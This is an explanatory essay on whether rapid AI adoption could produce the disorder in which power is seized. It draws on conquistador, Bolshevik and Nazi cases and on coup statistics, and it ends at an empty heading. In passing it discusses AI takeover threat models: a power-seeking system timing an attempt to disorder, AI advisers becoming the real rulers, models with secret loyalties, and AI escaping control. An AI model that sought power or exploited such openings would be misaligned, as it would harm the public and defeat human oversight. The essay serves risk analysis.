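# Could the AI Transition Create the Disorder in Which Power Is Seized?

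## What is the argument that AI could create its own period of disorder?

Many seizures of power have happened while institutions were already failing, such as during a lost war, after an economic collapse, or when the ruling elite had split and it was unclear who commanded the army. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have made parts of the argument that advanced AI could cause such a period by itself. On this argument, rapid automation, job loss, competition between developers and slow regulation would weaken institutions, and people using AI, or AI systems themselves, could then seize power. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for governments to keep up.

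In this debate, a seizure of power means taking control of a state or a comparable authority outside the accepted rules, by force or by abuse of legal office. Political scientists call it a self-coup when a leader already in office unlawfully takes more power. Institutional disorder means a period when the bodies that make, enforce and check public decisions can't do so reliably, or when their authority is in dispute. High unemployment and bitter politics don't meet that definition by themselves, because courts, police and parliaments can keep working through both.

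### Standing power and openings

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 Spanish soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. The emperor, who had just defeated his brother, let the Spanish approach because Pizarro promised peace, information and gifts. Pizarro ambushed the emperor, gave orders through him for some months, murdered him, and then allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco.

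Pizarro's standing power, meaning the access, resources and permissions an actor has in ordinary times, was little more than 168 men with better weapons than their enemies. A force of that size looks hopeless against a healthy and united empire, but the civil war and the plague gave him an opening, a temporary situation in which seizing power is easier than usual.

How much the conquistadors depended on disorder is debatable. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used their conquests to suggest that a fairly small AI might take over the world without a huge technological lead. After readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success, he limited the conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption". Then he read three long histories and withdrew the limit. One of his cases involved neither plague nor civil war. Afonso, a Portuguese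 commander, had conquered strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, but he too relied on local conflicts to find allies. So a takeover may not require a society to collapse. Factions willing to side with an outsider may be enough, and they arise fairly often in ordinary politics.

An AI system's capability is what it could do if given the chance, not what people have permitted or positioned it to do. A model that could run an army's supply network has no power over that network until somebody connects it. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments about dangerous AI rely heavily on the assumption that the systems could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, a power-seeking system faces a harder choice about whether to try. Disorder would plausibly improve its odds, because an attempt that would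 fail in a calm year might succeed while the people who would stop it are busy with something else.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Past seizures of power often depended on disorder.
2. AI will change work, security and government quickly.
3. Institutions will adjust more slowly than AI changes them.
4. The disorder that results will resemble the openings of the past.
5. Someone or something able to exploit that disorder will be present while it lasts.

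If all five hold, the arrival of advanced AI makes a seizure of power more likely than the systems' capabilities alone would.

Case histories of coups and revolutions are evidence about the first premise, but they can mislead because a list of successful seizures omits every crisis that did not lead to one. Statistical studies of coups and democratic breakdown help correct for this. They also let researchers separately examine established democracies, which are countries with a long, unbroken record of competitive elections and lawful transfers of power. The history of poor or newly independent states may be a bad guide to what happens in these countries.

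Researchers can test the premise about speed with employment figures and records of who has adopted AI and for what. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* describes the kind of rapid change that would matter most politically. AI agents that firms can hire as easily as remote workers could displace a large share of white-collar jobs in rich countries, across regions and all at once. Many of the people who lost their jobs would be young, or wealthy and well represented in politics. Leicht expects the turmoil to make sound, forward-looking policy unlikely. If so, rapid change would also slow the institutions that have to respond to it.

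The third premise is about regulatory lag, the delay between a change in technology and an enforceable public response to it. Comparing the dates of laws with the dates when AI systems gained new capabilities gives a rough measure of this lag. Race dynamics could lengthen it. Companies and states feel pressure to move faster and take more risk because rivals may get ahead, and a government under that pressure has a reason not to slow its own developers.

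The fourth premise looks like the weakest. Seizures of power tend to exploit specific kinds of disorder, such as a disputed succession or troops who do not know whose orders to obey. A tax office that cannot keep up with AI-written returns is in disorder by the definition above, but it offers a would-be dictator very little. Supporting the premise therefore requires showing that AI would disrupt the chain of command, or the courts and legislatures that could refuse an unlawful order, or at least split the elite badly enough that some of its members look for allies.

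The evidence relevant to the fifth is what governments, companies and AI systems can already access, and how AI systems behave in tests when they could gain by breaking rules.

### Who could use an opening

Office-holders start with the most power. They command soldiers and police, and in many countries they can declare an emergency. But they still depend on people who might refuse to go along with them. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the group Forethought, described how a head of state could get around those people by putting AI systems personally loyal to him into the military, then using them to cancel elections. A crisis would give him an excuse to install such systems quickly.

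Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, control the most capable systems and the computers to run them, but have no lawful claim on armed force. Hadshar gives the example of a chief executive who builds "secret loyalties" into models and uses them to seize control of government systems. Disorder might help such an executive by making officials less careful about what they buy, though this is a guess about how officials behave under pressure.

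A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, has only the access that people have given it or that it can take. If firms and ministries cause the disorder by handing work to AI too fast, they also give any misaligned systems access in the process. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, but by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, with obedient humans to put down those who rebel.

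The essay *Pathways to Collapse* sorts the dangers to government differently, into attacks by hostile outsiders, capture by domestic factions, and failures of AI built into institutions. A faction that captures the government is using an opportunity to seize power. A failed AI system can only create such an opportunity, and a foreign attack may do no more than that.

### Dangers that need no disorder

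In some of the best-known AI scenarios, seizing power doesn't require a period of disorder. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. Whoever controls the result, or the AI itself, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control even if everyone else resisted. Hadshar gave Qureshi a less extreme reason why calm might offer little protection. Anyone launching a coup today needs large numbers of people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI workers would remove that limit. If the same attempt would also succeed in a quiet year with working institutions, disorder was not the cause, and the case falls outside this argument.

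The other danger is that people lose power gradually, without a crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. It notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that pay for labour has taken about 60% for over a century. On this account, if AI replaces workers, wages no longer tie production to what households want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Companies that keep relying on human judgement lose to competitors that rely on AI, and it gets harder for voters to resist as the richest firms gain influence over policy and opinion. Economic growth could look excellent throughout. Because nobody has to plan any of this, watching for coups would not reveal it.

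Hadshar expects economic weakness and confusion about what is going on to make deliberate power grabs easier, and she names war and unemployment as distractions that power-seekers could exploit. Such distractions create only a modest opening, because institutions still function even though the people running them are preoccupied.

### Neighbouring claims

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond compares AI with the printing press. Printing was about two centuries old when the English Civil War broke out, but Hammond says the war came just as printed output took off. Cheap print let Puritan separatists and other dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament contested the authority of the Crown. This became even easier in 1643, when legal control of the press all but collapsed. Within a few years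 the English had executed their king. Hammond thinks AI puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between collapsing into fragments and becoming a surveillance state that restores order.

The English case supports him less firmly than it first appears. Fighting began in 1642, before the date he gives for the collapse of press control, so the war may have been as much a cause of freer printing as a result of it. Two centuries is also a long time for a society to get used to a technology. Printing had constructive effects too. Hammond himself told the Center for Humane Technology in a later interview that it was among the forces that helped states grow strong enough to provide property rights and the rule of law.

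Hammond's more detailed forecast, also in the Foundation for American Innovation series, starts from what he calls a null hypothesis, that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as printing was. If the US government barely changes, he expects office job losses to mount from about 2028. In his forecast for the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, tax audits dwindle, and regulators can no longer keep track of the economy. Private firms and gated cities take over one public service after another. This is institutional disorder, but the federal government withers and nobody seizes it. The forecast connects to a seizure of power only at the end, when engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and no institution remains that could stop them. Hammond argues that early, survivable disruption may destroy the institutions people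 will need later.

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI will bring a critical juncture, a period when a shock can set institutions on a new path. Its example comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population and made labour scarce, but its effects differed between east and west because their institutions were already slightly different. Eastern lords had the power to hold wages down and used it, and serfdom hardened there, while western lords lacked that power and feudalism weakened.

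Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen such differences because it affects so many sectors, access to it is so unequal, governments disagree about what it is, and technology changes faster than law. On the last point, they cite measurements by the evaluator METR showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling in well under a year. They write about divergence between countries and do not predict seizures of power. Still, the plague example is a reason for caution about the fourth premise, because if a shock's effects depend on prior institutions, AI might create an opening to seize power in one country and lead to reforms in another.

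Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use another of Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas, the "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only where state and society are roughly balanced. Too strong a state becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and too weak a one becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, they mean a system that matches or beats nine in ten skilled adults at most kinds of mental work. It could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials cheap and total surveillance or by arming private groups faster than the state can respond. The paper mentions coups only in passing. The argument about openings in effect links the two outcomes, because a slide towards an absent state creates the chance to seize power and whoever takes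 it builds a despotic one. Bullock and colleagues do not claim that sequence. They also note that democracies successfully absorbed the mass movements of the industrial age through social insurance and collective bargaining.

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to this argument. In his scenario, the step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. When it begins, at least three developers are within six months of one another, and governments have no detailed plan. War, misuse, a power grab by a company or a country, and AI escaping control all become serious threats at about the same time. Every actor behaves plausibly given its incentives, and "at least one part of this powder keg explodes". Hobbhahn calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for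 the future as a whole. The institutions in his scenario are too slow for the pressure on them, but they need not have broken down beforehand. Some of the resulting catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, are not seizures of power.

### The gradualist reply

Gradualists, among them Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, reply that capability is a poor predictor of upheaval because technologies take much longer to spread into everyday use across firms, governments and households than to invent. Bullock and colleagues expect large effects eventually, but they list many reasons for slow adoption, including old computer systems, employers' restrictions, untrained staff, regulation, and models that do well in tests and badly in the field. In one trial, a model identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly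 and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. If most adoption goes like this, jobs will be lost gradually and legislators will have time to respond. Nagar and Eaves agree that slower growth in capability would give governments time to adapt. On this view, the second premise fails and the fourth loses most of its support. However, the trial also counts against the gradualists, because a tax department that cannot act reliably on a correct warning is an example of the slow institutions in the third premise.

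## What openings did past seizures of power use?

The first premise of the argument is that past seizures of power often depended on disorder. Pizarro's conquest of Peru and Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico seem to support it, as do the Bolshevik takeover of Russia in 1917 and Hitler's takeover of Germany in 1933. But much of the disorder in these places did little to help the people who took power. Narrower conditions helped them, and these are easier to identify by comparison with an attempt in Berlin in 1920 that failed amid severe disorder.

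### Peru, 1532

The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in 1527, five years before Pizarro's ambush, of a disease that may have been smallpox, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. According to *Telltale DNA*, a 2026 article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, the deaths left a power vacuum that led to civil war, while provinces that the Inca had annexed by force revolted. Two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, fought over the succession. Huascar had the royal title and the capital, Cuzco, but according to Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War*, most of the army was in Quito, far to the north, where the veterans and their generals stayed loyal to Atahualpa.

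By November 1532 Atahualpa's captains had beaten Huascar and taken him prisoner. The archaeologist Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, points out that Atahualpa was a military governor with no legitimate claim to the title of emperor, and that the Spaniards knew this before they met him. Popular accounts nevertheless call him the emperor.

Pizarro had 168 men with horses, steel and a few guns, and a plan that had already worked once. Kokotajlo (2020) writes in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, whereas the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. On his way into the mountains, Pizarro exchanged messages with Atahualpa, then sent horsemen to Atahualpa's camp with gifts and an offer to fight his enemies. Atahualpa gave the visitors maize beer, which for the Inca was a sign that they were now his subjects,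 and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day in Cajamarca.

The Spaniards put their guns on a ceremonial platform in the plaza and hid their cavalry in the surrounding buildings. Atahualpa arrived in a litter with an unarmed bodyguard singing his praises, but without the hardened troops at the core of his army. The Spaniards cut down his litter-bearers, seized him and massacred those who could not escape the plaza. Pizarro let Atahualpa go on holding court because people still obeyed his orders, which made him far more useful alive. During his captivity, Atahualpa's men murdered Huascar, and Pizarro collected a huge ransom. In 1533 Pizarro executed Atahualpa anyway and chose an Inca prince acceptable to the nobility to replace him.

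World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* puts Atahualpa's army at 80,000. It did not storm Cajamarca after his capture, probably because an attack would have put his life at risk and he was still giving orders. Huascar's supporters had little reason to rescue the man who had defeated them. Covey argues that the Spaniards at Cajamarca did not believe they had conquered an empire, and later events support him. Manco Inca, whom they installed as a puppet, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Kokotajlo says the Spanish did not have full control until 1572. Peru could still defend itself after the civil war, but the war had given some Incas a use for Pizarro, and he badly needed their support.

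### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The Aztec empire was in better shape when Cortés landed in April 1519. It had a ruler, Moctezuma, and an island capital, Tenochtitlan, with more than 200,000 people. It was vulnerable because it had made so many enemies. An essay from CEMAA, a centre for Mesoamerican and Andean studies in São Paulo, argues that the main forces behind the fall of both Tenochtitlan and Cuzco were indigenous. Hundreds of communities resented paying tribute in goods and labour, and neighbouring peoples feared that they would be conquered next. Feuds within the ruling elite also played a part, though less often in Mexico than in Peru.

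Cortés had about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and his expedition defied the Spanish governor of Cuba. The University of Texas at Austin (2024) calls it good fortune that his route inland took him through Tlaxcala, an independent kingdom whose rulers fought him at first but then wanted his help against the Aztecs. From then on he led a largely indigenous army. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire, because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought, guided and translated for them.

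Cortés tried to take power twice. In November 1519 Moctezuma let him into the capital. Many scholars now think a traditional explanation, that the Aztecs took Cortés for a returning god, arose later to account for Moctezuma's hesitation. The historian Matthew Restall, in a Kirkus Reviews article, describes Moctezuma as a canny ruler who thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own position. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for months.

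This first attempt did not rely on an epidemic or a civil war, and it failed. In the spring of 1520 the governor sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest Cortés, who marched to the coast, defeated him and took over his men. Meanwhile the Spaniards Cortés had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city's people rose against them and, at the end of June, drove out Cortés and his allies, who suffered heavy losses.

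Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa 1995) traces the disease from the coast to Tenochtitlan, which it reached in September or October. It killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after he had ruled for only eighty days. New rulers of the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, normally raided subject towns to establish their authority. Cuitláhuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this, and Cortés detached the towns one at a time, often by diplomacy. Where chiefs had died of smallpox, he appointed new ones. He told the king of Spain that the local people had asked him to, but it was in his interest to say so.

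By May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats for fighting on the lake, and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. The capital held out until August and lost mainly because so many of its former subject towns had changed sides. McCaa quotes a military history that calls the victory "more political than military". In a book reviewed by HistoryNet, Restall portrays Cortés as a mediocre captain who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples that he had partly caused. If that is right, Cortés helped to create the opening he used. This matters for the argument about AI, in which the same technology weakens institutions and equips the people who exploit their weakness.

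### Petrograd, October 1917

Russia had two rival centres of authority for most of 1917. After Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March, leading members of parliament formed a Provisional Government to run the country until an elected assembly could write a constitution. In the capital, Petrograd, workers and soldiers elected a council, the Petrograd Soviet. The government controlled the ministries, but the garrison was loyal to the Soviet. In its Order No. 1, the Soviet told soldiers to obey military orders only when these did not conflict with its own. Nobody had elected the Provisional Government, which also put off land reform and kept Russia in a disastrous war.

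The Bolsheviks, a radical Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, began 1917 as a minority in the soviets. By October they had majorities in Petrograd and Moscow, as well as armed factory workers known as Red Guards. They owed part of this to the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky. In late August, by the old Russian calendar, the army's commander-in-chief, Lavr Kornilov, sent troops towards the capital. Kerensky believed that Kornilov meant to overthrow him and appealed to the soviets for help. Workers received weapons, railwaymen stopped the trains, and Kornilov's force fell apart without a battle. Many workers kept their weapons afterwards, and many officers were unwilling to fight for Kerensky.

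In October the government prepared to move much of the garrison to the front, which alarmed the soldiers. The Soviet had just created a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to defend the city, and the Bolsheviks dominated it. The committee sent representatives to each unit and told the troops to obey only orders it had signed. This took control of the garrison away from the government with almost no violence. When Kerensky tried to close Bolshevik newspapers on 24 October (6 November in the modern calendar), the committee's forces occupied the bridges, railway stations, telephone exchange and State Bank. Just over a day later they took the Winter Palace, where cadets and part of a women's battalion were guarding the ministers.

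A national congress of soviets opened that night. Moderate socialists walked out in protest, and the delegates who stayed approved the transfer of power. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), stresses that acting in the Soviet's name and presenting its moves as defensive greatly helped the party. Many soldiers who would defend the Soviet might not have joined an uprising by one party.

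Kerensky failed because he had hardly any troops to send against the Bolsheviks. Most of the garrison stayed in barracks and fought for neither side, which was enough to let the Bolsheviks take the city. He found a small force of Cossacks outside it, but Red Guards and sailors stopped them within days. Civil servants went on strike, and the State Bank refused to give the new government money until it sent armed men to get some. The Bolsheviks then won only about a quarter of the vote for the Constituent Assembly and closed it after a single day in January 1918. The opening in October let them take the capital, but it took a civil war lasting years to settle who would govern Russia.

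### Germany, 1933

German unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. Liu (2026) cites these figures in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. He notes that joblessness interacted with tight budgets, social conflict and an already fragile political order, and he treats the case as illustrative rather than predictive.

The constitutional breakdown began before unemployment reached its peak. A coalition government fell in March 1930, partly over how to pay for unemployment insurance, and no later chancellor could rely on a majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament. Chancellors turned to Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees. The Reichstag could cancel a decree, but the president could respond by dissolving it. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while President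 Paul von Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. Germans had lived under rule by decree for almost three years when Hitler took office.

One of those decrees removed an obstacle for him, the government of Prussia. The state contained about three fifths of the German population, and its Social Democratic premier controlled a large police force. In July 1932 the conservative chancellor, Franz von Papen, dismissed the Prussian government by emergency decree and put himself in charge. The Social Democrats went to court and did not call a general strike.

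Hitler had the largest party in the Reichstag and a private army, the SA, of several hundred thousand men. But his party had no majority, and its share of the vote fell from 37 to 33 percent between July and November 1932. Papen, who was out of office and wanted revenge on his successor, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. The conservatives expected to control him. Henry Ashby Turner argues in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that the outcome depended on the choices of a few men in January 1933 and could easily have been different.

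Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January 1933 was lawful. He seized power afterwards, which makes this the closest of the four cases to a self-coup. Hermann Göring, another Nazi minister, took charge of the Prussian police and enrolled about 50,000 men from the SA and allied groups as auxiliaries. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag. The next day Hindenburg used Article 48 again to issue the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended freedom of speech, press and assembly, allowed detention without charge, and let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police arrested thousands of communists.

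The Nazis still won only 44 percent of the vote in the election of 5 March. They had a majority with their nationalist partners, but Hitler needed two thirds of the votes in parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which would let his cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act passed by 444 to 94 on 23 March, with SA men in and around the chamber. Only the Social Democrats voted against it, and the communist deputies were in custody or in hiding. The bill would have passed even if every communist and Social Democrat had been present and voted no, but only because the Catholic Centre Party supported it.

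Hitler's opponents did not see each other as allies. The communists had spent years denouncing the Social Democrats as a kind of fascist, and the Centre Party hoped that a deal would protect the Catholic Church. The army's leaders stayed out of politics and liked Hitler's promise to rearm, so he never had to defeat them. Officials who would have hesitated to obey a rebel received their orders from a chancellor acting under a decree the president had signed.

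### Berlin, 1920

Thirteen years earlier, a group of German officers had tried to take power more openly. Germany had lost the world war and been through a revolution, and the Treaty of Versailles required it to cut its army to 100,000 men. At the end of February 1920 the government ordered a naval brigade of several thousand right-wing volunteers to disband. Walther von Lüttwitz, the general in charge of troops around Berlin, refused to accept the order. On the morning of 13 March the brigade marched into the capital, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

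No armed force stopped the Kapp putsch. The defence minister wanted to resist, but most of the senior officers he consulted, above all Hans von Seeckt, refused to order soldiers to fire on other soldiers. The president and most of the ministers fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. By that afternoon Kapp held the capital and the government buildings, and the army would not move against him, so he seemed better placed than Hitler would be on his first day in office.

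The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike. Perhaps twelve million people stopped work, and Berlin lost its trains, trams, newspapers, gas and electricity. Kapp could threaten strikers but had no one to replace them. Senior civil servants stayed away or refused his instructions, and the central bank would not pay out money without a lawful minister's signature. He therefore had trouble paying his troops or telling the country what his government had decided. Officers who had been waiting to see who would win began to abandon him. He resigned on 17 March and soon fled to Sweden.

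The general strike defeated Kapp but did not restore order. In Munich that same week, the army pressed Bavaria's Social Democratic premier to resign, and the right-wing government that replaced him stayed in power. In the Ruhr, the industrial region in the west, the strike grew into an armed workers' uprising, which the army brutally put down.

The strike against Kapp worked partly because jobs were plentiful in 1920. When Papen took over Prussia in 1932, union leaders had to consider that millions of unemployed people might take their members' jobs. Mass unemployment may therefore have both won votes for the republic's enemies and made strikes like the one that beat Kapp less effective. The same reasoning applies to a government that could replace strikers and officials with AI.

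### Which openings recur

Five kinds of opening recur in these cases:

- **Divided elites** look for allies against one another and may prefer an outsider to a rival.
- **Uncertain control of armed force** leaves soldiers or police unsure whose orders count, so that many of them wait.
- **Emergency powers** let an office-holder suspend the usual checks without openly breaking the law.
- **Lost legitimacy** means that few people will take risks to defend the existing authority.
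- **Distracted rivals** are busy with a war, an epidemic or another enemy.

| Opening | Peru, 1532 | Mexico, 1519–21 | Russia, 1917 | Germany, 1933 | Kapp, 1920 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided elites | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Uncertain control of armed force | Yes | After smallpox | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emergency powers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lost legitimacy | Yes | Among subject peoples | Yes | Yes | Partly |
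| Distracted rivals | Yes | After smallpox | Yes | Partly | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Kapp has a "partly" for legitimacy, for example, because much of the officer corps despised the republic, but millions of workers, and enough officials, still regarded it as the lawful government. Their belief probably did more to defeat him than anything the army did. Germany in 1933 has a "no" for control of armed force because the army obeyed its commanders throughout. Hitler came to power through an office whose orders soldiers and police already accepted, so he did not need them to be unsure whom to obey.

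In all four successes, somebody in authority also gave the eventual winner a way in because he looked useful. Atahualpa thought he was gaining a subject who would fight for him, and Moctezuma seems to have hoped for something similar. Kerensky turned to armed workers to stop Kornilov. Papen and Hindenburg wanted the support of Hitler's voters. Kapp had friends in the army, but no one in the government had invited him in. Disorder contributed to these invitations by making a nearer enemy look worse than the newcomer. For a modern equivalent, it is probably at least as important to watch what frightened governments hand over, and to whom, as it is to watch unemployment.

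### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo, whose 2020 essay treated the conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, thinks the conquistadors won through better weapons and greater strategic and diplomatic cunning, and that neither advantage was enormous. To separate the two, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. Kokotajlo doubts that those warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He suggests that they would have lacked the Europeans' practice. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports around Africa. An AI would have no such experience, but superior intelligence might make up for it.

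His critics replied that epidemics had already shattered these societies. If so, the Spaniards' success is weak evidence of how a small force would fare against a healthy society. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* takes a strong version of this view, saying that smallpox killed 40 percent of Tenochtitlan's population in 1520 alone and that Cortés could not have won without such help from disease.

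Historians disagree about how severe the Mexican epidemic was. Francis Brooks, a revisionist historian, called it a mild attack with "little further effect". McCaa reread the Spanish and Nahuatl sources and found that Brooks had misread several of them. He put the death rate well above Europe's but below the old claim of half the population. One of Cortés's soldiers later testified that more than a quarter of the people had died and that this had hastened the end of the fighting. Noticonquista (2021), a history site of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, concludes that smallpox was only one cause among several.

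The evidence for Peru is thinner. In 2026 researchers reported the first direct genetic evidence of smallpox from the period, in two of thirteen people buried at a site in northern Chile. But Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* dates the burials only to between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so we can't tell from them whether the disease arrived before Pizarro. One archaeologist told CIDRAP that archaeologists have not found the remains of the millions of people who supposedly died.

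Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Afterwards, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50. Cortés had controlled the empire for several months before the disease arrived, and it killed leaders in Tlaxcala as well as in Tenochtitlan. On Peru, he concluded that disease mattered mostly because it reduced the number of native troops and set off the civil war. A commenter objected that the book was too old to be a good guide and recommended modern historians. Those historians give much more credit to indigenous allies, which weakens the case for both Spanish cunning and disease as explanations.

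Kokotajlo's other reply was that Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign in the Indian Ocean succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. Afonso usually had about a thousand men, and in several battles the enemy had more cannon than he did.

Afonso took Goa in 1510 on the advice and with the help of Timoji, a local sea captain. The sultan who ruled Goa died that same year and left the throne to a boy, which created a succession problem, though a much milder one than Peru's. Afonso also wanted ports that a fleet could supply and defend, and did not try to govern the large states behind them. His campaigns show that a small force with good ships can take valuable places without a general collapse, but they are weaker evidence that it could take over a functioning state.

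An epidemic can disrupt a state's political organisation as well as reduce its population, but both sides in the argument about disease tend to focus on the numbers. Even if an epidemic had killed nine tenths of the population, the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered, which seems to favour Kokotajlo. But the state would have lost far more than nine tenths of its ability to act together. On McCaa's account, smallpox did some of its most important political damage by killing the ruler of Tenochtitlan when his successor had no time to secure the loyalty of other towns. To create a comparable opening, AI would have to disrupt command and allegiance, which is different from harming many people.

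### Failures that belong beside the famous successes

Cortés and Pizarro are famous because they won. Studying only winners can show how often successful seizures took place in disorder, but the argument about AI depends on how much more likely disorder makes a seizure. If nine in ten successful seizures happened in troubled years, but nine in ten of all years were troubled, disorder would have made no difference.

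Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that he hasn't left out a long list of failures, because the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas. This fairly answers the suggestion that the conquistadors were merely lucky, but there were failures. Narváez, the man Cortés defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513. The commenter on Kokotajlo's follow-up pointed to the Maya, who had no single empire and proved much harder to conquer. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

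The Maya case suggests that division alone does not make a society easy to conquer. Pizarro benefited from a dispute over a single throne, in a state where people were used to obeying whoever held it. The Maya had no such throne to capture, so the Spaniards had to defeat them again and again. A divided but centralised state may be the easiest kind to seize, and many modern states are highly centralised.

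The European cases also include failed attempts, often by the same people who later succeeded. In July 1917, with the war going badly and the government in crisis, armed demonstrators in Petrograd demanded that the Soviet take power. The Soviet's leaders refused, loyal troops arrived, and Lenin went into hiding. Hitler tried to start a revolution from a Munich beer hall in November 1923, when French and Belgian troops were occupying the Ruhr and a dollar cost trillions of marks. Germany's economy was arguably in worse chaos than it would be ten years later, but the Bavarian police still knew whose orders to follow. They opened fire on his march, and he went to prison.

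These comparisons are better evidence than the successes alone because they hold the country, and sometimes the leader, constant. But they come from a handful of episodes that historians found interesting enough to write about, and they leave out the many crises in which no one attempted a seizure. During the Great Depression in the United States, for example, about a quarter of the workforce had no job, and voters changed the government at an ordinary election. Finding out how typical that was requires counting the uneventful crises as well as the famous ones.

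## How often does disorder lead to a seizure of power?

Statistical studies account for crises in which nobody seized power by recording what was going wrong in every country in every year and checking whether a seizure followed. Most of the research is about coups, because they happen on a particular day and newspapers report them.

### How many coups have there been?

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled the list of coups that most researchers use. They define a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the chief executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They merged 14 earlier lists, checked doubtful events against news archives, and found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. More than two thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas,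 and twelve took place in Europe.

If the world had about 140 independent states in an average year, there was an average of one attempt per state every 19 years. This average is misleading because the attempts took place in only 94 states, some of which had ten or more.

The definition excludes many cases that matter here. Kapp's putsch would count as a failed coup, but Pizarro and Cortés would count as foreign invaders, and Hitler's seizure of power after he became chancellor would be excluded as a self-coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their candidate cases. They also exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. A technology company's takeover of a government would not count either, because the company's leaders hold no position in the state. Coup statistics therefore cover only part of the danger, which may not be the part that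 AI would affect most.

Powell and Thyne still update their data. They added an attempt in Niger on the day it happened, 29 August 2026, and warned that substantial revisions were coming. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) gives a total of more than 490 coup attempts since 1950. The *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, but 281 of these are conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Coups were most frequent in the mid-1960s and much rarer by the 2000s. They then became more common again, mainly in Africa, where allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful military takeovers between 2020 and December 2025.

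### Poverty, slumps and earlier coups

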